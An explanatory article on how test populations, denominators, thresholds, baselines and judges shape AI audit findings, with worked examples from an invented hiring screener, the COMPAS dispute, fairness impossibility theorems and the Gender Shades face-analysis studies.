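# How the choice of test population and baseline shapes what AI audits conclude

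## What an audit figure is made of

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system against a stated expectation, meant to hold the people who build or use it to account. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it roughly this way, after surveying 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and the work of journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultancies. Other researchers use the word more strictly. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) avoids it for tests that compare a system's performance across groups of people, because an audit in other industries is an official examination with agreed roles and procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits of the leading AI developers to rest on deep access to non-public information. In its broad sense, though,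 the word covers both a newsroom's analysis of court records and a government laboratory's test of face recognition software.

Most audits end in a number, such as how much more often a system misidentifies Black women than white men, or the 60% of safety tests it fails. That number depends partly on the system, but also on whom or what the auditor tested, which outcomes the auditor counted, what the auditor divided the count by, the system's cut-off, and what the auditor compared the result with. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, illustrates how much these choices can change the number.

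### One screener, several true statements

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. The software scores each applicant and advances everyone above a cut-off, called the *threshold*. An auditor runs 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B through the software. These 2,000 people are the *probe population*, meaning the people, files, images or prompts that an auditor puts through a system. The *target population* is the people or uses that the audit's conclusion is about, which here might be everyone who will apply to this employer next year.

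Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 250. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who actually have the property in question, here 50% in group A and 25% in group B. The screener makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, advancing 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| Figure | Divided by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all applicants in the group | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
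| Impact ratio | group A's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Qualified but rejected | the group's qualified applicants | 50 of 500 (10%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |
| Unqualified but advanced (false positive rate) | the group's unqualified applicants | 50 of 500 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| Precision | everyone advanced from the group | 450 of 500 (90%) | 225 of 300 (75%) |
| Share of all wrongly advanced | the 125 wrongly advanced in both groups | 50 of 125 (40%) | 75 of 125 (60%) |

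Every row is true of the same software on the same day. Much of the variety comes from the *denominator*, the number of cases by which an auditor divides the errors or outcomes. For example, the 75 unqualified people advanced from group B make up 7.5% of B's applicants, 10% of B's unqualified applicants, 25% of the people advanced from B and 60% of all the unqualified people advanced. The 10% is the *false positive rate*, which divides wrongly flagged cases by all the cases that the system should not have flagged. In this example, "flagged" means advanced. *Precision* divides correctly flagged cases by all flagged cases. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group.

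The screener applies the same standard to both groups, but two of these rows suggest opposite conclusions. The impact ratio of 0.60 suggests that the employer is harder on group B. A quarter of the people advanced from B are unqualified, against a tenth of those from A, which suggests that B faces a lower standard. Economists have applied the second kind of reasoning to lending, inferring that if the women who get loans default less often than the men, the bank must have asked more of the women. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this inference a logical fallacy. It fails for the screener because group B has three unqualified applicants for every qualified one, while group A has one, so a larger share of B's passes are mistakes.

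In symbols, with *p* for a group's base rate:

selection rate = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

precision = 0.9*p* ÷ (0.1 + 0.8*p*)

Nothing but *p* differs between the groups. For a third group with a base rate of 10%, the same screener would have a selection rate of 18% and a precision of 50%. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this label shift: the groups differ in the share of members who are qualified, but the software's inputs follow the same distribution for qualified people in every group, and likewise for unqualified people. They show that under label shift, any model that does not take group membership as an input has equal error rates across groups. However, a given score then corresponds to a different chance of being qualified in each group. A developer can correct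 this by giving the model the group label, but the error rates will then no longer be equal.

### Moving the population, the threshold and the baseline

Now the auditor builds a test set in which half of each group is qualified. This is reasonable, since more qualified applicants from B give a more precise estimate of how the screener treats them. The same screener, unchanged, advances 450 qualified and 50 unqualified people from each group. Both selection rates are now 50%, so the selection gap disappears and the impact ratio is 1.00. Precision is 90% for both groups, and each group accounts for half of the unqualified people advanced.

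The balanced set works well for measuring the error rates, which are the same as before, but poorly for measuring the selection gap, which depends on who really applies. Whether the auditor has made a mistake therefore depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity, defined over a target population, that the reported figure estimates. One example is the share of group B's applicants next year whom the screener will advance at its present threshold, whereas "the screener's bias" is too vague to be an estimand. To estimate that share from the balanced set, the auditor also needs to know B's base rate and put it into the formula above.

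The impact ratio also depends on the screener's threshold. If the employer lowers the threshold to interview more applicants, and the screener then advances 98% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified, the selection rates become 64% and 47%. The ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.73, even though no applicant's score has changed.

The *baseline* is whatever the auditor compares a rate with, which may be another group, another system, an earlier process or chance. Suppose that before the software was introduced, human recruiters advanced 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The screener's 30% rate for group B is 20 points below its rate for group A but 10 points above the recruiters' rate for group B. A lottery that advanced 40% of all applicants would have a better impact ratio than the screener but much lower precision.

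In hiring, the outcome is at least easy to count, because an applicant either advances or does not. Audits of chatbots need a *judge*, a person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, measured how far the judge and other such choices move a figure for a real system. The researchers, at Microsoft, set up 120 conversations between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a simulated user, played by xAI's Grok-4.3, which tried to draw it into deception. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 82% of the transcripts complied with the rules. Three reruns with fresh conversations gave 82% to 87%, which the researchers take as their *noise floor*, the amount by which results differ when nothing relevant has changed. Three reruns are a thin basis for that, but the other effects were mostly larger:

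- Grok-4.3, judging the original transcripts, passed 95% of them, and Anthropic's Opus-4.7 passed 80%.
- A different simulated user, and so a different probe population, brought the rate above 90%.
- The rate was about 80% when the judge could flag a transcript on any plausible evidence and above 90% when it needed unambiguous evidence. This works much like moving a threshold.

The order of the systems changed with the judge, so the judges differed in more than strictness. With GPT-5.5 as judge, GPT-5.5 led Opus-4.7 by 82% to 64%; with Opus-4.7 as judge, Opus-4.7 led by 97% to 80%. The two judges gave GPT-5.5 almost the same overall rate, but their verdicts differed on 26 of its 120 transcripts.

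### Description, inference and judgment

Three kinds of claim are easy to confuse: "the screener advanced 30% of these applicants from group B", "the screener advances 30% of applicants from group B" and "the screener is unfair to group B". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates such claims into descriptive, inferential and evaluative ones. It gives the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Expecting the same of future patients is an inference. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects, cost and whether three-year survival was the right thing to measure. The paper makes the same point about the attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw out unwanted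 behavior that a judge counts as successful.

A description needs honest counting and a clear statement of what the auditor counted. An inference from a test to behavior in use must also meet three requirements, which Kaur (2026) lists in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. First, the sample has to be large enough. If the auditor had found only 20 qualified applicants from group B and the screener had advanced 18, the rate would still be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%; with 225 out of 250, it runs from about 86% to 93%. Second, the test cases have to resemble the cases in use, and the balanced set does not meet this requirement for selection rates. Third, good performance has to carry over to cases outside the test, and it may not if the vendor tuned the software on the same résumés the auditor later used.

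The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now makes a similar division for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. In NIST's analysis of a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

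Real hiring data are also less complete than the invented example. An employer learns how well people do the job only by hiring them, and seldom finds out which rejected applicants were qualified. *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses this as the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. An auditor with ordinary records could compute the selection rates in the table, and perhaps the precision, but not the two equal error rates used to defend the screener.

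Judging whether a screener is unfair requires a standard as well as the facts, and different standards can give different verdicts. The screener fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. It passes a test of equal error rates and fails a test of equal precision. Passing a test doesn't settle much either, because the audit's records may themselves be biased. Suppose "qualified" in the audit means that past managers rated similar people highly, and that those managers underrated group B. Groups A and B each have 500 applicants who could do the job, but the records mark only 250 of B's as qualified. If the screener treats B's other 250 like everyone else marked unqualified, it advances 25 of them. In total, it advances 250 of B's 500 capable applicants, or 50%, against 90% in group A, yet the error rates in the audit stay perfectly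 equal. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this sort of distortion from the data alone, without knowing how the bias arose. They add that fairness depends on what a policy that uses the model does to people, and is not a property of the model in itself.

Some judgments don't need the inference. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluations of what happened to particular people from evaluations of what may happen to people in general. A rejected applicant with a complaint about last year's decisions needs the description and a standard, but not a prediction of next year's figures. Buyers and regulators usually need that prediction.

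### Who picks the cases

When a vendor or employer commissions the audit, it usually supplies the cases or has a say in them. Birhane and colleagues call such hired auditors internal, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them external and keeps "third-party" for people whom the organization has not hired. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Such audits are about to become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Developers also hold the logs of their systems, so they are mostly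 the ones who can sample real use.

A regulator can choose the test population itself or write rules for those who choose it. NIST has long run face recognition software on its own collections of mugshots and webcam images. In July 2026 it launched a program that tests AI models on datasets developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. New York City instead wrote rules in Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that the law does not specify what data an auditor should use and lets the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Under that rule, an auditor could leave a third group with 30 applicants out of the invented audit.

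Journalists tend to work from records of decisions that a system has already made. For its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the newsroom ProPublica got individual records through a public records request. *Access Denied* (2025) compares this kind of access with several others. Other outside auditors receive only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. An auditor can rebuild every row of the table above from these counts, but can't use them to find out whom the record holder left out or what results another threshold would have produced.

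Academics often have neither records nor cooperation, so they make their own test cases. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph, collected pictures of politicians from the websites of six parliaments because existing image sets contained so few darker-skinned women. Other researchers write pairs of fictitious résumés, or prompts that try to make a chatbot misbehave. Researchers who make their own cases control the probe population completely, but may know little about how it compares with the people and requests the system handles in use.

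## What arithmetic and simulation show before any system is tested

Arithmetic determines some of an audit's findings, whatever the system. An auditor who knows three of a system's rates can often calculate the fourth, and can tell in advance that two groups will not match on all four.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* truly have the property that a system looks for. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the system flags. FPR stands for the false positive rate, and PPV, short for "positive predictive value", is another name for precision. The system rightly flags *pN* × TPR people and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of wrong flags per right flag, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives an identity:

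FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the invented hiring screener, the false positive rate is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1 for group A and 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.1 for group B. Both are 10%, as they should be.

Now suppose the employer requires 90% precision in both groups, while still finding 90% of the qualified people in each. Group B's false positive rate must fall to 1/3 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 3.3%. An unqualified applicant from group A would be three times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The factor of three is the ratio of the two groups' odds of being qualified, *p*/(1 − *p*), so better software can't remove it.

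The problem disappears if the base rates are equal, because the odds are then equal too. It also disappears if precision is 100%, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups whatever their base rates. But a screener with perfect precision may still miss qualified people, and then its rejections will be wrong more often in the group with the higher base rate. When base rates differ, only a screener that makes no mistakes can have the same precision, error rates and reliability of rejections in both groups. Even that screener would advance 50% of group A and 25% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.50, which is worse than the flawed screener's 0.60.

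### COMPAS and its two denominators

The best-known case of this conflict is the dispute over COMPAS, the risk-scoring software that ProPublica investigated in 2016. Northpointe made COMPAS and sold it to courts across the United States. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Its table of errors used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

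| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

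ProPublica and Northpointe used the same counts to reach opposite conclusions about COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's May 2016 story, concluded that the software was biased against black defendants because it had flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe concluded that it was not biased because 63% of the black defendants it flagged did reoffend, close to the 59% of flagged white defendants who did.

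Denominators are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused two of them while defending its own analysis. In its reply to the company, it wrote that 349 of the 1,488 white defendants "categorized as higher risk" had no new arrest. But COMPAS had rated only 854 white defendants as higher risk, and the 1,488 are those who did not reoffend. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the gap runs slightly the other way with that denominator.

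ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a similar slip. It computes likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR) of 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and infers that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black one. The table shows the reverse. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending, and black defendants start with higher odds. A flag raises their odds from 1.06 to about 1.7, or 63%, and raises white defendants' odds from 0.65 to about 1.45, or 59%.

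Neither slip affects the main finding. Northpointe's objection that a score of 5 was too low a cut-off doesn't affect it either, because ProPublica found that the gap grew to threefold when it counted only scores of 8 and above. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found imbalanced error rates across the whole range of cut-offs and used the identity above to explain why. Some imbalance is unavoidable if precision is equal and base rates are 51% and 39%.

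On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's false positive rate for black defendants is 1.91 times its rate for white defendants. By the identity, this ratio is the product of 1.63 for the difference in base-rate odds, 1.38 for the difference in true positive rates (COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders but 52% of white ones), and 0.85 for the difference in precision. If precision and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of 1.63.

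ProPublica also answered the base-rate objection with a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, not including race, and the regression included only a few of them. The regression therefore can't separate an effect of race from the effects of factors ProPublica didn't observe.

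### The theorems, and who needs which number

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalyzed about 5,000 of the cases. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates were about as close at the other scores. If people in the same risk category reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, and black defendants reoffend more often overall, then a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants must be in the higher category. The same must be true among defendants who do not reoffend.

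Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores that needs no cut-off. They ask for three things. The first is calibration: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to have the property. The other two are that people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it should too. The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Call the average score *x* for people without the property and *y* for people with it. Then

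(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, both sides of the equation must be zero, so *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including software and judges. In an approximate version of the theorem, scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars had independently reached the same conclusion by December 2016.

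The theorems don't determine which condition to give up. A judge sees a score and doesn't know the future, so they need to know what share of people with that score reoffend. Northpointe argued on these grounds that ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to flag such a person anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

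Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can become a gap in punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone rated higher risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The difference in average penalty between black and white defendants who would not have reoffended is then the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If those penalties were 100 days in jail and none, the black defendants in this group would serve 45 days on average and the white defendants 23. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who favors equal error rates, told ProPublica that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

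The false positive rate also has a defect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions, because the denominator includes everyone who didn't reoffend, even people whom no sensible rule would have flagged. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that police can therefore lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the software rates as low risk. If Broward County had arrested 500 more such black residents, the black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 35% without benefiting anyone, and precision would have stayed the same.

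But precision depends on rearrest being a fair record of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that police may arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same offense. A score of seven could then mean the same chance of arrest in both groups but a lower chance of crime among black defendants. The false positive rates would be wrong too, so neither side can solve this problem by changing the denominator.

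Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so a flag no longer indicated the same risk for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that treating equally risky people differently violates the principle of equal treatment, and suggest changing what happens to the people flagged, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. Chouldechova's formula defines the harm as the error gap multiplied by the penalty gap, so a court could reduce the harm by shrinking the penalty gap in this way, without changing the scores. Broward County told ProPublica that it had made no changes.

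All these numbers need a caveat, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake in the two-year datasets that many later studies reused. Such a mistake affects some figures more than others. If the only problem is that a dataset holds too many reoffenders, the base rate and precision come out too high, but the two error rates are unaffected, because an auditor computes each one only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders.

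### Which outcome a ratio names

Suppose a lender approves 98% of applicants from one group and 96% from another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But the lender denies 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, so the ratio of denial rates is 2.0. Both ratios are accurate, so the lender could cite the first to defend itself while a critic cites the second.

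The American lawyer James Scanlan has written since the 1980s about a general pattern behind such cases. A letter to the medical journal *BMJ*, *Additional reason to require reporting of underlying rates* (2011), states that the rarer an outcome is, the greater the relative difference in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it. This happens because of the shape of normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Suppose two groups' test scores follow normal curves of the same width, with group B's average half a standard deviation below group A's. Lowering the pass mark then gives the following results.

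| Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio of pass rates (B to A) | Ratio of fail rates (B to A) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 | 19 points |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 1.8 | 17 points |
| 95% | 87% | 0.92 | 2.5 | 8 points |
| 99% | 97% | 0.98 | 3.4 | 2 points |

The two groups are as far apart in the last row as in the first. Yet an auditor who compares pass rates would report that the disparity had nearly vanished, while one who compares fail rates would report that it had more than doubled. A company that makes its test easier can therefore improve its impact ratio while worsening its ratio of rejections.

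The absolute difference is the same whether the auditor counts approvals or denials, since 98 − 96 and 4 − 2 are both 2. It is also easy to convert into numbers of people, as a gap of two percentage points means 200 extra denials for every 10,000 applicants. But it isn't neutral either, because it shrinks when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, as the last column shows.

Scanlan prefers to use the two rates to estimate the distance between the averages of the underlying distributions. Another letter to the *BMJ*, *Re* (2011), describes this method for medical trials. For approval rates of 98% and 96%, the distance is about 0.3 standard deviations. The method works if both distributions are normal and equally wide, but an auditor who has only two percentages can't check this, and rare outcomes fall in the tails, where real data are least likely to fit those assumptions. It is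 safer to publish both rates and their difference, because readers can compute every ratio from the rates but can't recover the rates from a ratio.

*Count the living or the dead?* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, summarizes a rule that Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues proposed for choosing the ratio. Under this rule, researchers should compare how many people experience an outcome when an intervention lowers its risk, and how many avoid it when the intervention raises its risk. The rule could help an auditor compare software with the process it replaced. It doesn't determine which ratio to use when comparing two groups of applicants, because group membership isn't an intervention.

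### Changing the mix

An overall rate is an average of the rates in its subgroups, weighted by their size:

overall rate = sum over subgroups of (share of cases × rate in that subgroup)

Suppose chatbot X fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 40% of hostile ones, and chatbot Y fails on 5% and 30%. On a test set that is half hostile, X fails 21% of the time and Y 17.5%, so Y looks safer. If only 5% of requests in real use are hostile, X fails 3.9% of the time and Y 6.25%, so X looks safer. The ranking depends on the share of hostile requests and flips when that share is 3/13, or about 23%. If an auditor publishes the separate failure rates for ordinary and hostile requests, each buyer can weight them by the mix they expect.

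By the same formula, two groups can have different overall error rates even when a system has the same error rate in both groups for each kind of case. Suppose a hiring tool misjudges 5% of clear-cut applicants and 50% of borderline ones in either group. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B are borderline, the tool misjudges 9.5% of A and 18.5% of B.

Pfohl and colleagues studied the best possible predictors, which return the true probability of an outcome given the information available, under six simple assumptions about how groups differ. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups under any of the six, even with unlimited and representative data.

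They propose adding a "controlled evaluation" to the usual comparison. The auditor reweights the whole population to match group B's mix of some characteristic, recomputes the error rate, and subtracts the result from B's actual rate. In the hiring example both rates are 18.5%, so the mix of applicants accounts for the whole gap.

Which characteristic to hold fixed depends on how the groups differ. Adjusting for the inputs works when people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Adjusting for the true outcome works under label shift (when groups differ only in how common each outcome is), and only if the model doesn't use group membership. In other cases neither adjustment is enough, but an auditor can still adjust for the model's score if the model is optimal for each group. Simulations largely confirmed this. In tests on US census survey data, the inputs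 explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, but generally not when predicting who has public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in the method. A terrible model that ignores group membership can pass the adjustment for inputs just as an excellent one does, because it is equally terrible for similar people in both groups. The arithmetic also can't explain why group B has more borderline applicants. The reason may be that the application form has no place for the kind of experience they tend to have. Holding "borderline" fixed would then remove the effect of the employer's mistake from the result.

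All of this assumes that the data represent the people the audit is about. If inclusion in the data depends only on the inputs or on group membership, a model that is optimal for each group still works for the full population. If inclusion depends on the outcome, as in a dataset that overrepresents reoffenders, the predicted probabilities will be wrong. If it depends on the outcome and on group or inputs, a given score may no longer mean the same thing in each group.

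### Small counts

The rates so far have been exact, but in practice an auditor has to estimate them, and the relative precision of the estimate often depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. Three failures in 100 trials give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Three failures in 10,000 trials give a rate of 0.03%, with an interval from 0.006% to 0.09%. In both cases the top of the interval is about 14 times the bottom. If one group has three failures and another has six, that is very weak evidence that failures are twice as common in the second group.

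A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper bound with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. The trials must be independent, so 300 rewordings of one prompt count as closer to one trial than to 300, and they must come from the population the claim is about.

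Small samples also produce false reassurance. Suppose a system fails on 3 of 100 cases from group A and 6 of 100 from group B. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a vendor might report that the audit found no disparity. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in B's favor to 9 points against it, so the result is compatible with both no gap and a large one. The auditor would need about 750 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true failure rates were 3% and 6%.

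Showing that two groups' rates are equal requires a different test. The auditor decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, say one percentage point, and then checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls between −1 and +1 points. Rates of 3.0% and 3.1% on 10,000 cases per group would pass, because the interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.6 points.

### Simulating a bad dataset

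These formulas cover random error in otherwise sound data. Outside auditors often have worse problems, because they depend on what the data holder hands over. *Access Denied*, a paper by three Oxford researchers, uses simulation to measure how such problems affect an audit. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending from records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and public health insurance coverage from survey data on 221,702 people in New York State. In each case, they made 100 random splits, training on 70% of the data and keeping 30% for the audit. An audit of the intact 30% gave a baseline interval for the racial gap. They then damaged the audit data in various ways and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside that interval. They also reassigned people's race to create versions of each case with a large racial gap.

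Cutting the sample by 70% left 68% of estimates inside the baseline interval. Below about 1,000 people, the estimates scattered widely. In one case with a true gap of 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to bias against the wrong group. The design probably exaggerates this a little, because the researchers retrained the model for every split, while a real auditor tests one fixed model. When the true gap was large, samples were very unlikely to point to the wrong group, though small ones could still misstate the size of the gap.

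Even a small amount of missing data distorted the estimates. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values of the five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group alone, only 72% of estimates stayed inside the baseline interval. Removing whole inputs before running the model shrank large gaps toward zero. An auditor can count blank cells, but usually has no list of the model's inputs and so may not know that one is missing.

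Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to published totals, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Surprisingly, noisy counts of right and wrong decisions for each group still gave accurate estimates of the gaps between groups, unless the noise was extreme or the sample small. Dutch investigators had only such counts, without added noise, when they compared outcomes in a childcare-benefit fraud system in 2021. Their analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

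All four generators of synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the real ones, understated the racial gap wherever there was one. One of them, PrivBayes, indicated parity whatever the true gap was. A plain table of totals was much better for measuring the gap between groups, even though synthetic data gives the auditor a full row for every imaginary person.

An auditor who has real records but no access to the model can try to rebuild it from a description and audit the copy. For the parole data, the sample had to be about 160% larger than the original audit set before 90% of estimates fell inside the baseline interval, even though the simulated auditors knew which model type and settings to use. The researchers also tested each kind of damage separately and took the recorded outcomes as correct, which real audit data seldom allow.

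## Laboratory tests of face recognition: which faces, compared with which

Auditors who test face software in a laboratory avoid most of the problems with borrowed records because they supply the photographs and know who is in each one. But they have to decide whose faces to use and, if the software compares faces, which people to compare with each other.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known test of face software, examined programs that guess from a single photograph whether someone is male or female, not programs that compare faces. In April and May 2017, the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians were convenient because their identities are public and government websites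 post their portraits under permissive licenses. The researchers picked these countries because they have many women in parliament, and because most people have dark skin in the three African countries and light skin in the three Nordic ones.

The two existing test sets that the researchers checked were much less mixed, with 80% and 86% of the people having lighter skin. For the new set, a dermatologist rated each politician's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.

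| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, which would mean dividing by everyone the software labeled female. But the numbers fit a different denominator, all the women in the group. Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for about 271 darker-skinned women gives 56 errors, or 70% of its 80 errors, consistent with the paper's statement that darker-skinned women account for 61% to 72% of each system's errors. So a reader who took the 34.7% to mean that IBM's software got about a third of darker-skinned women wrong was right, despite the paper's definition.

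The overall error rates in the bottom row depend on the mix of faces. In IJB-A, one of the older test sets, only 4% of the faces were darker-skinned women and 59% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, and the same error rate in each group, IBM's overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2%. A company that looked only at its overall accuracy on such a set had little reason to suspect a problem.

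Photo quality could also have produced the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa's 437 members separately, since their photographs were the most consistent. The three systems' error rates for darker-skinned women there were 24%, 36% and 33%. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, which limits the comparison, but the results make photo quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

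IBM replied that a new version of its software had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own re-creation of the test. Microsoft announced that it had cut its error rates for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. In a follow-up, Actionable Auditing, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the original photographs through the updated products in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that publicity led the first three companies to improve, though it can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to faces other than these politicians'.

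Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into a category, while face recognition software turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and computes a score for how similar the two lists are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that many people cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

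### Members of Congress among the mugshots

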